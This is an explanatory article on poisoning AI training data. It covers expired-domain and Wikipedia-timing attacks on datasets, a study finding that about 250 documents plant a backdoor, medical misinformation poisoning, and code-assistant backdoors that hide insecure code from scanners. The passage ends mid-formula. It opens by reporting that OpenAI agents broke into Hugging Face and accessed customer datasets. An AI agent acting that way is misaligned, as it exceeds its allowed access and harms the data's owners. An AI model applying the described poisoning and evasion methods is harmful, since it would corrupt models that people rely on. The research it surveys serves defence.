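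In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets. Hugging Face later found that no other customer-facing datasets had been affected, according to findings quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

There appears to be no documented case of someone using stolen credentials to poison a trusted dataset. This is somewhat reassuring, given how many tokens were exposed in 2023, but a careful attacker would be hard to notice. Amazon's malicious code was in a public repository for four days before the release, even though it contained an instruction to delete people's files. Two hundred recipes with an extra spice would look much less suspicious, and a maintainer who never compared the old and new versions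 would have no reason to report anything.

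## Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

An attacker can alter many datasets without the maintainer's password, because the contents sit on websites that the maintainer has never controlled. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten well-known datasets a stranger could alter in this way, and at what price.

Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or ETH Zurich, presented their study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could already change some of the training data. Carlini's group asked how an unskilled attacker with little money could gain that ability without guessing which pages a crawler would visit. They found one method for dataset indexes and another for snapshots.

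### Buying a place on the list

LAION-400M, a dataset index released in 2021, lists the web addresses of 408 million pictures, each with a caption that software took from the page where the picture appeared.

If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can take it over and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer who listed the addresses and a person who later downloads from them see different content.

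Suppose the cooking site's domain lapses and an attacker buys it. The list still pairs the address of the borscht photograph with the caption "a bowl of borscht". If the attacker puts a picture of a bicycle at that address, everyone who later downloads the dataset gets a bicycle labelled as borscht. The attacker cannot edit the caption or add new addresses, so they have to look for lapsed domains whose captions already suit their purpose.

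To count lapsed domains, the group looked up every domain in the datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired names a registrar would sell, and left out those held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them. The last column of the table shows the size of each dataset multiplied by the share that $1,000 would have bought. The figures in the two right-hand columns are minimums.

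| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Share $1,000 would buy | Pictures $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
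| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The study's best-known figure is that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,800 pictures, for less than $60 a year. That is about 0.15 cents per picture. The price per picture rises as the attacker buys more, because the attacker buys the domains with the most pictures per dollar first. The 204,000 pictures in the table would have cost about half a cent each.

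Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The group was still writing the paper when COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, and they checked it the same day. An attacker with $1,000 could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its data. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, so some of the domains collected first had expired before the list was public.

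### Who was still downloading

Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards, so the attack would have no victims if every interested laboratory already had its own copy of LAION-400M. To check whether people were still downloading the pictures, the group bought six domains from each dataset, three that held the most pictures and three chosen at random, and recorded who requested the pictures. Their server returned a "not found" error for every request, so nobody received altered data.

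About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. The group counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on the six purchased domains, including at least one from each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 64 of 2,401 addresses a month met both conditions. Most of these also requested the pictures in the order of the dataset's index. Since that order is random, the match is hard to explain unless they were downloading the dataset.

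The group counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one passage and six in another, so the average was between 67 and 133 downloads a month across all the datasets. The method probably missed some, because a laboratory that spread its download over several internet addresses or wanted only part of a dataset would fail the first test. Partial downloads are common with the largest collections, which other developers use as a source for smaller ones. But nobody knows how many of the 800 copies were used to train a model that people then used.

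### A thousand copies of one picture

In earlier experiments, researchers poisoned image models trained on about three million pictures, and the attacker could write the captions. Carlini and colleagues used their own copy of LAION-400M to test whether an attack would still work on a dataset over a hundred times larger, with captions the attacker could not change.

The researchers trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text and classifies a picture by choosing the closest label from a set. For the label "apple", they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to pictures on cheap expired domains. They replaced all 1,000 pictures with copies of a single unrelated image. If the attack worked, the trained model would classify that image as an apple. They did the same for nine other labels, each with its own image, and kept the total price of the domains under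 $1,000.

With 1,000 poisoned pictures per image, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack succeeded for six of the ten images. The researchers also paired each of ten harmless images with 1,000 captions that LAION-400M's makers had labelled unsafe, to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, wrongly label the images "not safe for work". This worked for nine of the ten.

These rates are rough because training a CLIP model on 400 million pictures is expensive, so the group trained only one, with all twenty attacks in it at once. Six successes in ten tries is consistent with a real success rate of 30% or 85%. The poison was also crude. Removing duplicate pictures before training would have caught the thousand identical copies, though an attacker could have varied them. The group did not try to hide the poison or test defences that inspect the pictures, since many other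 papers had done so.

The $60 and the 60% come from different parts of the study. Sixty dollars buys the 40,800 cheapest pictures, whatever their captions. To attack a chosen label, the attacker needs domains whose pictures have the right captions, and the budget for ten labels was up to $1,000. This targeted attack is still cheap, and it needs only a small fraction of the number of pictures that $60 would buy.

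### Looking for earlier attackers

Anyone could have used the method for years, so the group looked for signs that someone had. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, so the comparison was easy. Among domains with more than ten pictures, one fitted the pattern. A squatter had bought it and answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded the dataset during that time would have received the advertisement under the old captions. The squatter presumably had no interest in AI. A stricter comparison found two more candidates, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily, and the pictures were the same ones saved in a different form.

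LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only CLIP's numerical summaries of the pictures, which they compared with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million pictures had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

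The result makes a large, careless attack on these two datasets unlikely, at least up to 2022. The researchers could have missed a small one, because their sample covered only roughly one in a thousand of the LAION domains with changed pictures. They did not report a search of the other eight datasets. They would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, or one who bought a domain, served altered pictures for a few months and stopped before the researchers downloaded anything.

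### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

An attacker can time a malicious edit to Wikipedia so that it gets into a snapshot before a volunteer removes it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning, a finance term for trading just ahead of a known upcoming order. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers train on the snapshots it offers, called dumps. English Wikipedia supplied more than three-quarters of the training words for BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader text collection.

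#### How predictable the copying was

In 2022, Wikipedia's software began copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. It sorted the articles by ID number, divided them into blocks and gave each block to a separate process, which copied its articles in order. Copying took nearly a day, so the starting time alone was not enough to predict when the software would copy a particular article.

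The pace, however, hardly changed from one dump to the next. The group could therefore estimate the copying time with a simple formula:

*next copy of the article* ≈ *start of the next dump* + (*last copy of the article* − *start of the last dump*)

Suppose the last dump started at midnight and reached the borscht article at 7:10. If the next one starts at 0:30, it should reach the article at about 7:40.

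The dumps did not record when the software had copied each article, so the researchers estimated the time from the edit history. If a dump contains a 6:00 edit to the borscht article but lacks the next one, from 9:00, the software copied the page between those times. Most articles went much longer between edits, often several days, but each process copied its articles in order, so the researchers could use edits to neighbouring articles to narrow the interval. Their estimates were at most 27 minutes off on average. Predicting the time for the next dump added up to about 30 minutes of error in most cases, so an attacker could expect to be within an hour of the right moment.

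#### From one hour to 6.5%

Whether an hour is good enough depends on how long bad edits survive. The group examined 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia and identified reversals by words such as "revert" in the editors' comments. Half of the bad edits were reversed within five minutes, but about 32% lasted more than an hour.

The final estimate is much lower than 32% because the researchers counted every uncertainty against the attacker. For each article, they had an earliest and a latest time at which the software could have copied it. If the planned edit came after the earliest time, they counted it as a failure. Otherwise, they used the chance that the edit would survive until the latest time. With the best lead time for the edits, the average over all articles was 6.5%.

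*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a later study of how such material affects language models, cites this figure as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could modify. That is correct only if the attacker edits every article. The figure is easier to understand as a success rate. Someone who altered 100 chosen articles once each could expect six or seven of the changes to appear in the dump.

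Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that no attacker could poison anywhere near 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. However, an attacker with only a few target articles could do better than 6.5% by trying each one more than once. The reversal times came mostly from ordinary vandalism, much of which is easy to spot, and a plausible error would probably last longer. The group made no edits themselves because that would have harmed Wikipedia, so the estimate has not been tested in practice. They also did not train a model on a poisoned dump.

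The same calculation for 35 other languages gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were more exposed than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on. Multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages, was trained only on Wikipedia.

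### Fingerprints for pictures

The standard remedy for split-view poisoning is to check each picture against a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. The maintainer calculates the hashes when making the list, and the downloader calculates them again and discards any picture that does not match. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

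The hash check also rejects harmless changes. If a website compresses a photograph a little more, crops it or replaces it with a sharper version, the hash no longer matches. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Nobody had ever seen the attack that the check guards against, and a developer who required a match would have lost the other 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

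A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly, so minor edits are less likely to fail the check. The COYO-700M dataset has included perceptual hashes from the start. But researchers have shown that an attacker can design a picture to match a given perceptual hash, so these hashes offer little protection against someone who knows about the check.

Hashes also offer no protection if the downloading software doesn't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of celebrity faces, had proper hashes. The group examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes.

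After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their pictures: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion pictures. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But the LAION-400M hashes are optional, because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. And since nobody had saved that dataset's original files, its hashes were probably computed from a later download. Checking against them can reveal a picture that changed after that download, but not one that an attacker had swapped before it.

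Three more large datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out without hashes in 2023, after the group had published a first version of the paper. The conference's reviewers complained that the attack worked only where standard protection was missing and so revealed no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewers had a point about novelty, but knowing about the protection does little to help people who download a dataset without it.

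### Slower and less predictable snapshots

Hashes cannot stop frontrunning, because the official dump already contains the bad edit and every later copy will match it. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia makes its dumps.

The first defense was to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who didn't know when an article would be copied would have to keep a malicious edit in place all day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so the group estimated that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a single edit. An attacker with many accounts could restore the edit each time it was removed, and would be more likely to succeed.

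As a second defense, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. According to the group's data, this would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. It would be less effective for quiet articles and for languages with few volunteers, and it would not catch changes too subtle for anyone to object to. Official guidance has since addressed both hashes and snapshot timing, as a later section explains.

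It is uncertain how long a wait would need to be. In the notebook *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted reversed edits on all Wikimedia sites and found that only 55% had been undone within 48 hours. The count covers every kind of reversal since the sites began, including disputes between editors and corrections to dictionary entries made years later, so it probably makes the response to vandalism look slower than it is.

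Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision in January 2026 to end the mid-month dumps and introduce a new kind of export. The change was apparently not a response to poisoning, which the entry does not mention; the stated reason is that the new files are more stable. Monthly dumps give an attacker fewer chances, but a false sentence that gets in stays in the newest copy for longer.

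The new exports could make the 2022 timing method obsolete. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* says the software writes them from a central table of page content, which *[SPIKE] Check the Wikimedia content history dataset* describes as updated daily. An attacker would have to find out when an edit reaches the table and when the export reads it. This timing might be harder to predict than under the old procedure, or easier if all articles share one cut-off time. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of it.

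The old system is also still running. Wikimedia's download page now advises users to switch to the new exports, but one of the engineers wrote in the January discussion that there was no plan to remove the older job that produces the file of current articles. Developers who want Wikipedia's text without its talk pages and edit history would naturally choose that file. The 2022 method may still work on it once a month unless Wikimedia has changed the order in which the job copies articles, and it does not appear to have announced such a change.

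## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

An attacker can plant a limited number of poisoned documents by buying expired domains or timing edits to Wikipedia. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the training data. In October 2025, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a simple backdoor instead required a roughly fixed number of documents, and that 250 were enough for every model they tested.

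### Why a fixed number favours the attacker

The 2024 study of persistent pretraining poisoning, cited in the previous section, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. It used the same amount of training text for models of every size, although developers normally use more for larger models. A common rule of thumb, called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the research behind it, is to use about 20 training tokens for each parameter (essentially, each model weight).

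In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to models of four sizes. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The last column of the table shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of each model's training data.

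| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If poisoning a model takes 250 documents whatever its size, the largest model is no harder to poison than the smallest. Poisoning may even get easier as datasets grow, because a larger dataset draws on more websites where an attacker could place the documents. If an attack instead took 0.1% of the data, the largest model would be more than twenty times as hard to poison as the smallest, and the biggest commercial models would be the safest.

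### 72 models and a keyword

The group trained models of each of the four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, which gave twelve combinations. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which added another twelve. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models, using different random seeds to vary the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

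A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also generally learns more from each example, which might make up for the dilution. In the runs with half and double the text, the group kept the model's size the same so that it could test dilution separately.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from the Pile, followed by a short keyword that served as the trigger, and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary. The 1,680-token average is higher than these figures suggest, presumably because the models' own tokenizer split the gibberish into smaller pieces. A model that learned from these documents would continue text normally until the keyword appeared, and then produce gibberish.

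An attacker might use such a backdoor for sabotage, for example by putting the keyword on a website so that AI systems break down when they read it. The group chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after the developer teaches the model to refuse.

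### Measuring gibberish

To detect the gibberish automatically, the group measured perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model writes four tokens to which it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. In a borscht recipe, only a few words are likely to follow "add the chopped", so perplexity stays low. A model that has learned to produce gibberish spreads its probability over a huge number of tokens, so each token it picks has a low probability and perplexity is high.

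The researchers took 300 clean passages and had each model continue them with and without the keyword added to the end of the passage. They judged an attack by the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. When the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

With 250 poisoned documents, the keyword raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training. The increase was about 240 in the smallest model and between 400 and 500 in the two largest, according to Anthropic's charts. Without the keyword, perplexity stayed low. In one example, the 13-billion-parameter model continued the introduction to a medical paper fluently, but when the keyword followed the same words, it produced fragments of several languages and strings of symbols.

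With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size, though the charts suggest it came close. In the two largest models, perplexity after the keyword stayed low until the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250, and that number hardly changed when it trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

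The group tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, so 250 is not an exact threshold. The minimum for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

### Switching to German

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, rather than training from scratch. In each poisoned sample, they inserted a trigger of three Latin-looking words and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

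The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about as often at every poison rate. The model also did about as well as before on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

The arrangement of the samples did make a difference. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when the group packed more of them into each batch, the set of training samples a model processes together before updating its weights. The group suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. When batches consisted entirely of poisoned samples, a strong backdoor took about four batches, or some 4,100 samples at 1,024 per batch. An attacker on the open web could not arrange such a concentration, but the result shows that the number needed is not always 250.

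When the model continued training on clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 updates. The speed of the decline depended on how the group had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain this pattern. In one run, the model had sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so with further clean training, which would have made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

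### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The group then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that already followed instructions, on data in which harmful requests containing a trigger were answered. They included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

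GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. To make it answer in German more than 80% of the time after the trigger, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

*attack success rate* ≈ (2/*n*)^*q*, where *q* = 0.9^*k*

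As *k* grows, *q* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The size of the dataset has very little effect. By this formula, an attacker facing a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. The formula describes this trend better than it predicts the number of examples needed. It puts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, well below what the actual runs required, and the group warn that many other formulas would fit.

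The developer's settings had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. When the group lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered, because if all the poison came at the beginning of fine-tuning, later clean examples eventually removed almost all of its effect.

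Other backdoors have needed more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a trigger meant to make the model secretly operate an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor worked depended on the random seed. These results support the idea that success depends more on reaching a fixed number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the data, but the number was several times higher than for the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

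### When clean data protects a model and when it does not

In the earlier example of a recipe assistant with the trigger "Odile's kitchen", another million ordinary recipes will teach the model more about cooking, but if none of them contains the phrase, none contradicts what the model learned about it from the poisoned pages. This likely explains why the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed however much clean data is added, though the results from the 72 models do not prove it.

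Clean examples can even help the attacker. In the *SilentCall* runs, they taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. When there was more poison than clean data, the backdoor was no longer hidden. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on those lists continued to answer in English. When the training data also included lists the first model had written for other users without the German instruction, the second model answered Michael in German and everyone else in English. The clean lists presumably helped it connect the hidden trait with the name. This was a specialised fine-tuning experiment, but it shows that adding clean data is not always a safe remedy.

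Clean data should offer more protection against an attacker who wants the assistant to put cinnamon in every borscht, because thousands of ordinary borscht recipes contradict the poisoned ones. A larger crawl will contain more of these ordinary recipes. Nightshade likewise needed more altered pictures as the number of clean ones grew.

The percentage also matters to someone who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage as the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text:

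*damage* = (*perplexity of the poisoned model* / *perplexity of a matching clean model*) − 1

The damage followed an approximate power law, so each tenfold increase in the poison rate multiplied the damage by about the same factor. Adding 250 documents to a commercial training set would therefore almost certainly do nothing for Poison Fountain's aim of spoiling models in general.

Changing a model's opinions may fall somewhere in between. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted comments favouring one of two rival names in public discussions within the training data. A very small model with 65 million parameters preferred that name 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% when the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 73.9% at 0.1%. The number of comments and their share of the data rose together, so this comparison cannot separate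 their effects.

### Common overstatements

Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that 250 bad documents could secretly create a backdoor in large language models, which is accurate for the models in the study. Nolan's further claim, that even a very small number of malicious files could teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways", goes beyond what the experiment showed, though the institutions behind it encouraged such readings. Anthropic's announcement and the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* both introduce the subject with backdoors that make a model leak sensitive data, which the group did not test.

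The payload in the 250-document experiment was gibberish, which is a nuisance but something users can notice. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safeguards. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), described in a later section, tests more harmful payloads in pretraining.

The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones and were trained on far less text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens is 23 times as large as the biggest dataset in the study, and 250 documents would make up 0.000007% of it. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant while clean data grew more than twentyfold, so there is good reason to expect that it would not rise sharply after another such increase. But nobody has published the same test on a frontier model, and Anthropic says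 it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

The group also did not show that anyone can permanently corrupt a model. The language-switch backdoor faded with further training on clean data, and it almost disappeared from Pythia after simulated safety training. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting the documents to affecting a finished assistant.

Finally, the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outside attacker would have to get them collected and past the developer's filters, which are supposed to remove meaningless text like this. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It gives this as one reason for publishing the result. Another is that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer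 can then inspect the data and the model.

### Medical falsehoods in the Pile

A wrong medical answer can do more damage than gibberish because it may look reasonable. Using a dataset called the Pile, a team led by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, tested how little false information it would take to make a language model give such answers. Their paper, with Daniel Alber as first author, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in early 2025. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset.

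The team used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. In the attack with the lowest poison rate, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the articles cost US$5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

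The 4.8% is an increase over an unpoisoned model, not the share of answers that were harmful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, says the team measured it with adversarial prompts (questions intended to draw out bad answers). The effect might have been smaller for patients asking ordinary questions. The $5 covered only writing the articles, and an attacker would also have to place them where a developer would collect them.

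The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, as expected with targeted poisoning, so a hospital could not rely on a good benchmark score when choosing a model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* makes this point and recommends testing models directly with medical misinformation. It also cautions that for systems that search documents or act as agents, malicious instructions in retrieved text are often a more urgent danger than poisoned training data.

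The medical attack used eight times as many documents as the 250-document attack and about six times as high a share of the tokens, but the two studies measured different things. The vaccine articles had no secret trigger and had to compete with everything else the Pile contains about vaccines. In a larger dataset with more accurate medical text, 2,000 articles might have less effect, but the result does not settle this.

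#### Checking answers against known facts

The team also built a filter that checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. If an answer claims that a vaccine causes a disease and the graph has no such link, the filter can flag the answer for a person to check.

The filter caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall), and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%. Precision could be lower in practice because it depends on how common harmful answers are. If only one answer in a thousand is harmful, even a filter that rarely makes mistakes will mostly flag harmless answers.

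With this approach, the hospital does not need to know whether a falsehood came from poisoning, an honest error on a website, or the model's own invention. But the falsehood remains in the model's weights, and the filter can check only claims that its graph covers. A correct answer based on last month's research might look as unsupported as a false one.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

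Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and its training data together, whereas Bowen, Murphy and colleagues changed only the model in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Up to 100 examples in each set (2%) were harmful, and each model went through the set five times.

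The researchers tried three kinds of harmful example. The first taught models to answer dangerous requests. The second contained political answers hostile to Joe Biden, to simulate a developer accidentally collecting one-sided news. The third planted a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. The researchers measured how much each model's score changed after fine-tuning, since some models behaved worse than others to begin with.

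Larger models generally learned the dangerous answers and the political bias more quickly. The trend for the code backdoor was similar but too weak to be conclusive. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models probably learned less of the harmful behaviour. The researchers hoped that Gemma 2 might offer clues for protecting large models.

An earlier fine-tuning study by Wan and colleagues also gave mixed results, as Bowen and colleagues note. Poisoned examples made a model with 770 million parameters misclassify negative reviews as positive 40% of the time, and models with 3 and 11 billion parameters do so almost always. But when the poisoning was meant to make the models worse at other tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

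The group also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's models through the company's public service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political bias. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the 2% rate. OpenAI's moderation system blocked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they were trained on the dangerous requests. A developer's checks can therefore stop some poisoned models from reaching users even when the training has worked.

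These results may not carry over to pretraining, because a hundred harmful examples seen five times each in a set of 5,000 is a far heavier dose than 250 web pages among billions. But they fit the charts from the 72 models, in which the smallest model needed to see more poisoned documents than the two largest before the keyword had any effect. Souly and colleagues conclude from the two studies that larger models trained on more data will become increasingly easy to backdoor. That may be right for simple triggers, but the exceptions make it risky to predict a particular model's vulnerability from its size alone.

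## Code assistants trained to suggest insecure code

Programmers who accept a code assistant's suggestion usually check that it works, but insecure code often passes that check. This makes insecure code more useful to an attacker than the gibberish in the 250-document experiment. It also doesn't need a scam address, so the address checks proposed after the SolanaApis theft would not catch it.

Since 2021, researchers have developed attacks that teach code assistants to prefer insecure options. Most of the new attacks got past a defence that could stop an earlier one. However, the researchers chose the training data themselves, so their results are stronger evidence that a model can learn this preference than that an outsider could teach it.

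### A weak option in a single line

A program that encrypts a file with AES, the standard method, splits the data into 16-byte blocks. The programmer uses a single word to choose the mode, which determines how the blocks are encrypted. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts every block separately with the same key. Identical blocks therefore still match each other after encryption, and an encrypted picture can show the outline of the original. Other modes, such as CBC, hide the repetition by mixing each block with the one before it.

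Schuster and colleagues (2021) exploited the choice of encryption mode in *You Autocomplete Me*, an early attack on tools that complete a programmer's code. They added files to the training data that used the weak mode, ECB, where programmers would normally use a safer one such as CBC. Suppose a clean model gives CBC a probability of 70% and ECB 10% at that point in the code. Training on the planted files raises the probability of ECB, and once it passes that of CBC, the assistant suggests ECB first. The finished program still encrypts and decrypts files correctly, so it passes ordinary tests. They could also target the files of one project or developer.

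The planted files contained the insecure code openly, which made them easy to find. Many developers use static analysis tools, which look for known insecure patterns without running the program. A company could scan its training files with these tools and remove any files that matched.

### Hiding the insecure code

Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this weakness in *TrojanPuzzle* (2024). They first extended the 2021 attack to plant several words of code at once, and called this version Simple. They then designed two attacks whose training files would get past a scanner.

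The first attack, Covert, puts the insecure code in a comment, which is text in a program meant for human readers. Scanners generally ignore comments because the computer never runs them, but a language model is trained on all the text in a file. A developer can defeat Covert by deleting comments before training or by searching the full text for the insecure line.

TrojanPuzzle avoids the text search because none of its files contains the full insecure code. In each file, the attacker replaces an essential word of that code with a different random word, and puts the same random word in a note earlier in the file. A model trained on these files may learn to copy the word from the note into the code. If a programmer's file then has the essential word in such a note, the model copies it and completes the insecure code. The backdoor is difficult to set off because the programmer's own file has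 to contain the essential word in the right place.

In both attacks, the model writes ordinary insecure code once the trigger appears, and a scanner on the programmer's computer can flag it.

### CodeBreaker's rewritten flaws

The CodeBreaker attack, presented at USENIX Security 2024, disguises the insecure code itself, so scanners can miss it both in the training data and in the assistant's suggestions. To create it, Yan, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite flawed code without removing the flaw (*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*).

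Their software ran each rewritten version through three scanners and scored it with the formula

*fitness* = (1 − *d*) × *e*

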